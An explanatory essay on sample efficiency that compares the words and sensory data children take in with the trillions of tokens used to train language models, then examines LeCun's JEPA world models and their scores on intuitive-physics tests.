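# Sensory data, text and sample efficiency: why people learn from less than AI models do

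## What does it mean to learn from less data, and how large is the gap in words?

Sample efficiency is a machine learning term for how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Someone who plays decent chess after a hundred games is more sample-efficient at chess than a program that needs a million. The term often comes up in discussions of why language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need so much more text than people do. A person becomes a competent adult after hearing and reading perhaps a few hundred million words, while companies train the leading language models on tens of trillions.

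People also see, touch and move while they listen, and text contains none of that. So the gap might exist because people get kinds of data that the models lack, or because brains learn more from each example, whatever its kind. Part of the gap might also be a counting error.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers start the parameters at random values, then pretrain the model by running a huge body of text through it and having it predict what comes next at every point. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Later stages turn the model into an assistant or train it on tasks such as programming.

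A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. At each position, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, and the training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token the probability *p*, the loss at that position is −ln *p*. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The model's loss is the average over the whole text, and lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 4 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

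*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives figures for this process in Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters from the research group EleutherAI. The model's perplexity was still above 60,000 after about 3 million words, but fell to about 11,000 after 103 million and 111 after 3.2 billion. The paper also tracks the model's score on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Pythia scored 44% after 103 million words, 60% after 413 million, 65% after 1.6 billion and 72% after 3.2 billion.

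Sample efficiency can be read straight off such a series. Pick a level, say 65%, and the cost in data is 1.6 billion words. A learner that got there on 100 million would be sixteen times as sample-efficient, at that level and on that test. (Both qualifications matter, and loose comparisons between people and AI usually drop them.)

How much data a model needs depends on the training procedure as well as on the model. After 100 million words, the training program had adjusted Pythia's parameters only 64 times, because it ran about two million tokens through the model between adjustments. Someone who had only 100 million words would use smaller batches and go over the text many times, so the 44% doesn't show that a model can't learn grammar from that much text.

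### Words for people, tokens for models

The usual figure for a child is 100 million words by early adolescence. It comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023 in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a child gets. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children take in 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. A smaller limit of 10 million words represents the first two to five years. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the competition has a practical aim as well as a scientific one, because training on trillions of words is very expensive and techniques that work with less data might also make large models cheaper to train.

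The yearly range is based on recordings. In 329 families around Denver, children aged 2 to 48 months wore a small recorder in a pocket for whole days, and software estimated how many adult words reached the microphone. The average was about 12,700 words in a twelve-hour day, or 4.6 million a year, and it hardly changed with age after the first few months. The count included overheard speech as well as speech addressed to the child, but excluded television and other children. No child in the sample was older than four, so the figure for a twelve-year-old is an extrapolation, and it excludes reading.

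Frank (2023) gives wider bounds in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. At the upper end, a child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and some 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds around 10 million words a year, which brings the total for a literate twenty-year-old to as much as 400 million. At the lower end, a child in a home with little speech hears perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

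The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate falls between these bounds. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and arrives at 200 million by adulthood. The hourly rate is plausible, since *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews studies of young children with averages from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour. But the Denver recordings are near the bottom of that range, and a person would have to keep up the 2,000 for about fifteen hours a day to reach 200 million by eighteen. The total is probably too high for most people, which would make the gap between people and models look smaller than it is.

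The counts for models come from what their makers choose to publish. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, meaning written by other models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, gives more than 32 trillion for both versions of its V4 model. The model card for Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5* gives about 48 trillion, but that model handles images, video and audio as well as text, so some of those tokens may not be words. Bigger or better models are not always trained on more tokens. Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* on 27 trillion, though it has more than three times as many parameters as *MiMo V2.5*.

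Token counts depend somewhat on the tokenizer. Motif 3, a model with a strong emphasis on Korean, was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by its own tokenizer, which can pack several words into a single token. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers tried.

The table converts tokens to words at three quarters of a word per token, then divides the result by the human totals. It treats all of a model's tokens as text.

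| Human learner | Trinity Large (about 13 trillion words) | DeepSeek-V4 (about 24 trillion) | MiMo-V2.5 (about 36 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech (6 million words) | 2.1 million times | 4 million times | 6 million times |
| Twelve-year-old, BabyLM figure (100 million) | 130,000 times | 240,000 times | 360,000 times |
| Adult, Patel's figure (200 million) | 64,000 times | 120,000 times | 180,000 times |
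| Twenty-year-old who reads a great deal (400 million) | 32,000 times | 60,000 times | 90,000 times |

The ratio ranges from about thirty thousand to six million, depending on which person and which model are compared. Most of that range comes from the choice of person, since the choice of model changes the ratio by less than a factor of three. For the same kind of person, the ratios have grown since the first estimates. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap for a child at three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), whereas the BabyLM row of the table now shows more than five. Frank estimated at least three orders of magnitude for the most literate adults and up to five for children, but the largest training set in that comparison held only a few trillion tokens.

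Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. No published set comes near that. The leading American companies might have one, but outsiders cannot check. Moonshot, a Chinese company, also left out the total number of training tokens when it described the training of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese-language explainer. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that language training sets grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a set of one trillion tokens in 2022 would have grown to nearly 190 trillion by 2026. That is about four times the size of Xiaomi's set, so either growth has slowed or the largest sets are unpublished.

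### Why the ratio is not yet a fair comparison

Every number in the table is one lifetime total divided by another. A ratio of sample efficiency would divide the data a model needs to reach a given level of a skill by the data a person needs to reach that level. The two ratios are the same only if the model and the person reach the same level of skill and neither could have reached it with less data.

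People and models end up knowing different things. The training text for Motif 3 spans several languages, mathematics, program code and technical writing. Someone who read at 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day for sixty years, would get through about 5 billion words, less than a thousandth of it. Much of that text supplies facts that no single person knows, so it would be odd to count all of it as text needed to learn English. Models also don't need all of it for every skill. The best BabyLM entries, trained on about as many words as a child encounters, outscored Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions, on the competition's own tests. For the skills in those tests, a ratio in the hundreds of thousands overstates how much more text a model needs than a child.

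Differences in testing also make the gap harder to measure. Frank observed that researchers tend to give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. Better-matched tests would remove some of the apparent gap, but Frank expected a good part of it to remain, because human adults could pass most of the tests then used for models after encountering only a tiny fraction of the language that models had.

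The word count also leaves out sensory data. Patel estimates that including it would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but other methods of counting give very different answers. There is no natural way to convert what a person sees into a number of words. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models, and warns that systems "can only be compared directly within the same domain".

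Sample efficiency can also be judged by how much data a learner needs for one more skill, rather than by its lifetime total. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that even if we add the teenager's sixteen years of looking at roads and moving about, the total is still three or four orders of magnitude below what the self-driving programmes of Waymo and Tesla have used. Patel makes the same point about office work. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and one common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. These figures are rough, but they bear on sample efficiency more directly than the lifetime totals do, because by this stage the model has already been trained on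 trillions of tokens.

A pretrained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. By this measure, a model can need as few examples as a person to learn one more skill. But the model loses what it learned this way once the prompt is gone, while a teenager who learns to drive can still drive next year. Whether models are bad at learning new things therefore depends a good deal on whether the learning has to last.

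### What might explain the difference

Frank proposed three candidate explanations, and was careful to say that more than one could be true.

One difference between children and AI models is prior knowledge. Evolution has already shaped a child's brain before the child hears a word. Some psychologists think infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. Others think the brain's structure only constrains learning so that such knowledge forms quickly. Either way, a child has far fewer possibilities to rule out than a network whose parameters start at random.

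Another is multimodal grounding, which means connecting words to the things people see, hear and handle. A toddler who hears "cup" while holding one gets the meaning more or less directly. A model with only text has to work it out from the words that tend to appear near "cup".

The remaining possible explanation is that the language children get is social. Adults simplify their speech for a child and respond to what the child says. A model in pretraining predicts text that people wrote for other people, and it cannot ask what they meant. As support, Frank pointed to the later training stage in which people rate a model's answers, which probably explains why chatbots respond so appropriately. This is weak evidence, because a model can learn to respond more appropriately without learning from less data. A direct test is hard to run because so little speech to children has been transcribed.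 Warstadt and colleagues found fewer than 10 million words available in total, less than a tenth of the BabyLM budget.

These ideas, and the doubts about the counting, lead to three rival explanations of why AI models need more words than people do. The first is that models lack sensory data, and would need far fewer words if they also received the sights, sounds and actions that go with a child's words. The second is that the brain's learning method gets more from each example of any kind, so a model with a camera would learn as inefficiently from pictures as it does from text. The third is that most of the gap comes from an unfair comparison between people, who have an inherited head start and years of experience, and networks that begin from random numbers.

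## How much information reaches a child through the senses?

If models need so many words because they lack sensory data, the amount of sensory data people get matters. Estimates of how much visual data a four-year-old has taken in run from about 70 megabytes to about 70 million gigabytes. Almost all of that range comes from counting at different points between the eye and the hand, rather than from disagreement about children.

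Most of these estimates are in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight bits make a byte, and a trillion bytes make a terabyte.

### LeCun's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who spent twelve years at the head of Meta's AI research and has since founded a company to build AI that learns from video. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun started from the 16,000 hours that a child has been awake by the age of four, which is 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about two million fibres between them. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the total is

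57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 1,150 terabytes. For comparison, LeCun took a language model with a training set of 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes a token, that makes 20 terabytes. The child has received more than fifty times as much as the model, and had overtaken it after about 300 hours of looking around.

Eighteen months later, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), a seminar at New York University, LeCun put the rate at 1 byte per fibre per second, which gives the child 115 terabytes. The model's training data had grown to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 90 terabytes. The child now received only about 1.3 times as much data as the model.

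LeCun kept his conclusion, but his argument for it had to change. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from when he used the larger figure, he inferred that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, because far more data arrives that way than through language. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using the smaller figure to argue that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, because a child sees about as many bytes in four years as a person could read in 400,000 years. He made the same comparison at a 2026 summit in Paris, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. But this comparison shows only that eyes take in bytes faster than people can read them, and human reading speed doesn't limit how many bytes a language model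 can take in.

These totals are for sight alone. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun said that touch has a similar bandwidth and hearing a little less. If so, adding them could nearly triple the total, though he gave no calculation for either.

### What an optic nerve carries

Sixteen thousand waking hours works out at eleven hours a day, which is reasonable for a small child. A million fibres per eye is the standard count, but the rate per fibre is doubtful.

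In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the guinea pig retina sends to the brain. They played short films of natural scenes on the retina and recorded from its ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. A cell's firing varies partly because the picture changes and partly at random. They showed each film 60 to 100 times, and any difference in a cell's firing between showings of the same film had to be noise. They subtracted this noise from the total variation and found 6 to 13 bits a second per cell, depending on the type of cell.

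A guinea pig has about 100,000 of these cells in each eye, and together they send some 875,000 bits a second, just under 9 bits per cell. A human eye has about ten times as many cells. If they send information at the same rate, one eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality YouTube stream at about 8 million bits a second.

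LeCun's later rate of one byte, or 8 bits, is therefore very close to the rate measured when an animal looks at an ordinary scene, and the earlier 80 bits was about nine times too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* made much the same correction, with about 2 megabytes a second in place of LeCun's 20. The earlier 80 bits is closer to what a fibre could carry if strong stimuli kept every cell firing fast. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that an optic nerve could then carry up to 100 million bits a second, or 100 per fibre.

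Other measurements are both higher and lower than Koch's. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, and only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice and 6.2 in isolated retinas, which suggests that measurements made outside the animal are a reasonable guide. The cells in awake mice fired much more often, but each spike carried less information. The human figure is still extrapolated from rodents, though it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

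This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so treating them as independent and adding up their rates counts some information twice. Koch and colleagues acknowledged this and offered their total to give a sense of scale. The two eyes also see largely the same things, so LeCun's two million fibres deliver much less than twice the information of one million.

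### A twelve-year-old against 40 trillion tokens

The BabyLM figure of 100 million words is for a child of about twelve, who has been awake for about 200 million seconds. If one eye sends 10 million bits a second and the second eye adds a fifth to that (the fifth is a guess), the two eyes have sent 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes, by that age.

A simple way to measure the text is by storage. At two bytes a token, 40 trillion tokens, near the top of the published range, take up 80 terabytes. This overstates the information in the text, because much of any text is predictable from what came before. English carries only about one bit of information per character, an estimate that Zheng and Meister take from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A token of about four characters then holds 4 bits, and 40 trillion tokens hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 20 terabytes.

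The table shows how many times as much data the child's eyes have sent to the brain by age twelve, for both fibre rates.

| Text | Sight at 10 bits a second per fibre, allowing for overlap (300 terabytes) | Sight at 80 bits a second per fibre, two full eyes (4,000 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens, by storage (20 terabytes) | 15 times | 200 times |
| 10 trillion tokens, by information (5 terabytes) | 60 times | 800 times |
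| 40 trillion tokens, by storage (80 terabytes) | 4 times | 50 times |
| 40 trillion tokens, by information (20 terabytes) | 15 times | 200 times |

With the measured fibre rate and a current training set, the child has received between 4 and 15 times as much data as the model. That ratio is much lower than the one LeCun originally gave for a child a third of that age.

The figure of 15 overstates the child's lead because it leaves out the predictable part of the text but keeps most of the predictable part of what the child sees. Koch and colleagues looked at patterns in each cell's firing over stretches of up to 40 milliseconds, so their method didn't account for longer-term repetition, such as a bedroom looking much the same as it did yesterday. If we could remove that repetition too, the 300 terabytes would shrink, probably by a lot, and the lead might disappear.

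### The same experience in tokens

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens with the senses included, which would be far less data than the models get. An eighteen-year-old who was awake for sixteen hours a day has had about 380 million waking seconds. A hundred billion tokens spread over that time comes to about 260 a second. If a model cuts each picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and turns each patch into one token, a picture takes 256 tokens, so a hundred billion tokens is enough for about one rather coarse picture a second. The upper end of Patel's range would allow a few pictures a second.

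People probably see more than that. LeCun once estimated about ten images a second, or a billion by the age of five, according to Analytics India Magazine. At 256 tokens each, ten images a second comes to nearly a trillion tokens by the age of eighteen. Thirty images a second, a common frame rate for video, comes to 2.9 trillion. Dividing each of those images into a finer grid of 32 by 32 patches raises the total to almost 12 trillion, close to the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large. These estimates differ only in the frame rate and patch size they assume.

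Counted in bytes, a child receives more data than the models do, but counted in tokens, even an adult receives less. The two counts disagree because a token can hold almost any amount of information. At Patel's rate of 260 tokens a second, each sensory token has to represent some 46,000 bits of what the eyes send to the brain, whereas a text token holds about 4 bits.

### Ten bits a second

Information can also be measured by what people do with it. Zheng and Meister collected such measurements from nearly a century of research. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. A record holder at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded first looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits, or 12 a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards corresponds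 to 18 bits a second. Some activities have higher rates, such as reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50, so Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a range of about 5 to 50.

These rates include only what affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that when someone types, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key a little harder does not.

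Zheng and Meister argue that our feeling of seeing far more than this, a whole scene in sharp detail, is an illusion. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze, and we don't notice because we can always look at the next thing. They suggest testing this by asking the guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the room.

The rate falls by a factor of a billion between the light and the typing. *The restless brain* gives figures for several of the stages, including one for the optic nerve that is about a tenth of the estimate from guinea pigs. The table shows each rate as a total over the 16,000 hours that LeCun assumed for a four-year-old.

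| Where the count takes place | Bits a second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10 billion | 72,000 terabytes |
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 11,500 terabytes |
| Optic nerve of one eye (scaled up from Koch and colleagues) | 10 million | 72 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 gigabytes |
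| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes |

At 10 bits a second, a twelve-year-old has taken in at most 250 megabytes. A 40-trillion-token training set holds 20 terabytes of information, which is 80,000 times as much. That brings the gap most of the way back to what it was when we counted only words. On this measure, language makes up about a quarter of what a child takes in, because a hundred million words of five letters each hold about 60 megabytes.

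So if the right rate is 10 bits a second, sensory data can't make up for the missing words. But these experiments measured how much information people can use at once, and people might also learn from things they never act on or notice. Zheng and Meister answered this objection using an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised to match what they saw. Normally a kitten sees edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the kittens' brains had adapted perfectly, the kittens would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general features of natural scenes, such as their typical colours, also take only a few bits to describe.

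This answer seems too quick. The range of angles is one very simple fact about a visual world, and someone who can recognise thousands of faces and objects has learned far more than a handful of such facts. The 2 bits also measure what a kitten ended up learning, not how much it had to see to learn it. Identifying which of two slightly loaded dice is on the table takes only one bit of information but may take hundreds of rolls, and sample efficiency is about the number of rolls. The 10 bits a second is a limit on how much people can act on or deliberately memorise, and doesn't measure how much experience they needed to become competent.

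### Is a byte of sight worth a byte of text?

LeCun infers that visual data is important from how much of it there is, but this works only if a byte from the eye is worth roughly as much as a byte of text. The retinal recordings give good reason to doubt that. Koch and colleagues found lower information rates with natural films than earlier experiments had found with white noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television. By this measure, a child who stared at static for four years would receive more bits than one who looked at the world, but would learn almost nothing.

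LeCun acknowledges that much of the signal is useless for learning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he describes a camera panning across a room. A model might predict that there will be a wall and a light, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet, and he says that attempts to make models predict every pixel failed for about ten years. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which a model predicts an abstract description of what comes next, meant to omit whatever is irrelevant or unpredictable. This may well be the right way to learn from video, but it is hard to reconcile with the byte count, because the 115 terabytes include the details that JEPA is meant to omit.

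LeCun's better argument is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, as Le (2025) reports in *Model Distillation*. Video has far more of it than text does. In self-supervised learning, a model learns by predicting hidden or future parts of the data from the rest, without labels from people. If the parts had nothing in common, there would be nothing to learn. A model can roughly predict a dog's hidden hind legs from the rest of the dog in a photograph, but it can't predict a hidden patch of static from the static around it.

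That is true, but not all redundancy is useful. A child who has seen the bedroom wall a thousand times learns very little from seeing it again. The useful part of the stream is what the child can't yet predict but could learn to, and it is probably a small share of the total. The byte counts don't measure that share. The whole stream also can't be necessary for general intelligence, since, as Patel points out, people who are blind or deaf are generally intelligent too.

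The share also depends on who is learning. Someone with the key to an encrypted film can recover all of it, but to anyone else it looks like static. Ordinary scenes may be a little like this. A learner with more computing power or a better method can find patterns that another would have to treat as noise, so there may be no single figure for how much useful information a child sees. A brain could learn more than a present-day model from the same four years of video. Sensory data and better learning would then be hard to separate as explanations, because the data would help only a learner that was good enough to use it.

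Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, put the opposite objection to LeCun in the interview. He said language is already compressed, so each byte of it may hold far more wisdom than a byte of video. The sentence "Cups fall when you let go of them" contains about 33 bits. One eye sends that many in three millionths of a second, which is too short a time to learn anything about gravity by looking. Fridman thought that with enough text, a model could piece together such facts even where nobody states them, for instance from jokes about people who knock things over. LeCun disagreed. He said that people don't bother to tell each other what everyone already knows, and that most of what babies learn about the physical world never gets into text.

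## What might video and other sensory data teach that text does not?

People who think models need sensory data usually argue from what that data contains, because counting bits can't settle the question. They hold that text leaves out much of what any child knows about the physical world, and that more text won't supply it. If they are right, video should teach models things that are hard to learn from text, such as what happens to a ball that rolls behind a sofa.

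### What text leaves out

The argument rests partly on LeCun's remark that people don't tell each other what everyone already knows, and partly on the claim that words omit most of what they describe. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an entry number in a table that speaker and listener share. "Car" brings to mind a box on four wheels only because the listener already knows what cars look like. The paper also mentions a parlour game in which one player describes a picture and another, who can't see it, tries to draw it. The drawing is close enough for a third player to guess the subject, but it never matches the original. A text-only model learns from a vast number of descriptions without ever seeing a picture.

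Good text may also run out. LeCun estimates that the internet holds about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, according to The Next Web. At three bytes a token, that is 33 trillion tokens, about the size of DeepSeek's training set. The estimate is rough, and companies can add synthetic text, but a laboratory would struggle to find ten times as much human writing.

An older argument is that text alone can't supply meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Every definition would lead to more unknown words, so the learner could never connect any of them to things in the world. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and concluded that at least some words have to connect directly to what we perceive. As Xie and Alanwar recount, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later applied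 the argument to language models, holding that a system given only the form of language has no way to learn what the words mean.

Taken strictly, this argument implies that no amount of text would be enough, so it doesn't bear on sample efficiency. A weaker version does. Even if text can eventually teach what a cup is, handling one may be a much faster way to learn.

AI's strengths and weaknesses also seem to fit LeCun's theory. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks which are easy for people and animals are often hard for machines, and the other way round. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, see this paradox in systems that often beat people at mathematics and programming but struggle with common-sense physics. LeCun often points out that no machine can do what a house cat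 does. The hard tasks are mostly ones that people learn by watching and doing, as his theory predicts. But we would expect the same pattern from evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been doing algebra for a few thousand, so we may find seeing and moving easy because we inherit much of the skill.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before taking any. In the same lecture, LeCun called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

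AMI has raised over a billion dollars, and a pitch deck from AMI Labs (2025) lists a video foundation model among its first projects. LeCun said in Paris that the company's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen, but AMI seems to have published no test scores for them. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that AMI's vice-president, Michael Rabbat, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". Most of the public evidence comes from Meta researchers' models, which have the same general design.

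### How a JEPA learns

That design is the JEPA, LeCun's alternative to predicting every pixel. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, learns from clips a few seconds long. The training program hides a large block of the picture for the whole length of the clip. A neural network called the encoder turns what is still visible into a representation, which is a list of numbers for each small patch of video. A second network, the target encoder, processes the whole clip, including the hidden block. A third, the predictor, starts from the first encoder's output and guesses the numbers that the target encoder produced for the hidden block. The loss is the distance between the two:

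loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − target representation of the hidden part |

The program then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the loss smaller, and goes on to the next clips.

A model that predicts the hidden pixels themselves must give one answer even though the future is uncertain, and it does best by averaging the possibilities. Suppose a white ball rolls behind a screen and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. Each side of the picture will have a brightness of 1 if the ball appears there and 0 if it doesn't. If the model always predicts the ball on the left, it has no error half the time and a squared error of 2 the other half, because both sides are wrong. Its average error is 1. If it predicts a brightness of one half on each side, its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore favours predicting a faint grey ball on both sides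 over a white ball on one. With thousands of uncertain details in every frame, the whole prediction becomes blurred.

Language models avoid this because they give each token on a finite list its own probability, so they don't have to average "left" and "right". There are too many possible video frames to list in the same way.

A JEPA avoids the problem by leaving out details that its predictor cannot predict, such as the carpet texture in LeCun's example. The encoder can drop these details because it learns together with the predictor.

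Diffusion models avoid blur in another way. They start from random noise and gradually refine it into one possible future, so they don't have to average them all. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a world model that works partly this way, generates up to a minute of sharp video. This makes it hard to accept the statement in AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that generative approaches "do not work well" on unpredictable sensor data, at least if the aim is to make convincing video. The video doesn't settle whether these approaches learn as much about physics. Diffusion is slow, because each imagined step takes several passes through the network.

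The freedom to leave things out has a danger of its own. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right, the loss would be zero, and the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA guards against it by making the target encoder a slow-moving average of the encoder. After each step,

new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × encoder weights,

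where α is just below 1. The program never adjusts the target encoder directly to reduce the loss, so it can't simply make the targets easier to hit. A collapsed model would still get a perfect score, but in practice training rarely ends up there.

Other JEPAs penalise collapse explicitly. One is AVJ-WM, a world model from Meta described in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Its training adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − *s*) for each number in the representation, where *s* is the number's standard deviation across a batch of clips. A constant representation has a standard deviation of zero, so it receives the maximum penalty. Copying one varying number into every position would avoid this penalty, so a second penalty applies when the numbers rise and fall together.

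### Tests of intuitive physics

Developmental psychologists study what babies expect by showing them two nearly identical events, one of them impossible, and timing how long they look at each. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA a version of this test. The model gets the first frames of a video and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. Its "surprise" is its prediction error, the distance between the predicted representation and that of the actual frames. The model passes if this error is higher for the impossible video in a pair, so guessing scores 50%.

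V-JEPA had trained only on ordinary videos, yet it scored 98% on IntPhys, a test made of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. Two multimodal language models and a model trained to predict pixels did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video, less than two weeks of a toddler's waking life, still scored above 70% on IntPhys. It went through that video about 2,000 times, so it needed less data but not less computing. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a learner can pick up such knowledge without having any of it built in. V-JEPA was much better at noticing that an object had vanished than at judging collisions or whether one solid object could pass through another.

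The 98% score now looks doubtful. IntPhys makes some of its impossible videos by joining the start of one video to the end of another. Each video has its own faint noise, one or two levels of grey out of 255, and the noise changes at the join. Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a program that detects only this change, and it picked out the impossible video in 99.8% of pairs. They then made the noise continuous and retested several models. They didn't retest the model that had scored 98%, but three of the four successors they tried scored 12 to 28 points lower than before.

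Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) had already released a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene comes as a set of four videos. In the two possible videos of one set, a ball rolls straight along a clear path or changes course at a brick. In the two impossible ones, it rolls straight through the brick or changes course with nothing in its way. A model therefore can't do well by always marking the same kind of movement as impossible. V-JEPA 2 did best of the models they tried, scoring 57.5% in its best run.

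The table gives the newer scores from Villar-Corrales and colleagues, along with the human score from Bordes and colleagues.

| | IntPhys, original | IntPhys, repaired | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | 99.8% | – | – |
| V-JEPA 2 (its best size) | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 77.4% |
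| People | – | – | 96.4% |

The JEPAs clearly beat chance on the repaired videos but scored at chance on IntPhys 2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better, even though they had the harder task of judging each video without a matching one to compare. This counts against LeCun's view that language models are a dead end. It is weaker evidence against the value of sensory data in general, because both models take in images and video as well as text, and outsiders can't tell how much each kind of data contributed.

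The JEPAs might also have learned more than this kind of test shows. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. The ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the hole. V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped in both cases, so it depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the error was higher at the place and time of the impossible event. For a V-JEPA partway through training, the error there and then gave a different verdict from the error over the whole video in 28.7% of pairs, though the two mostly agreed by the end of training.

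Researchers can test a model without relying on prediction error by using a probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from the model's internal numbers. Hristov and colleagues used a simple probe to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. It was right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with a model trained to predict pixels. This is weak evidence for LeCun's view that abstract prediction teaches more physics. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used a more powerful probe that combines information across frames, and found that V-JEPA 2 and a pixel-predicting model scored almost the same, at 78 and 76.

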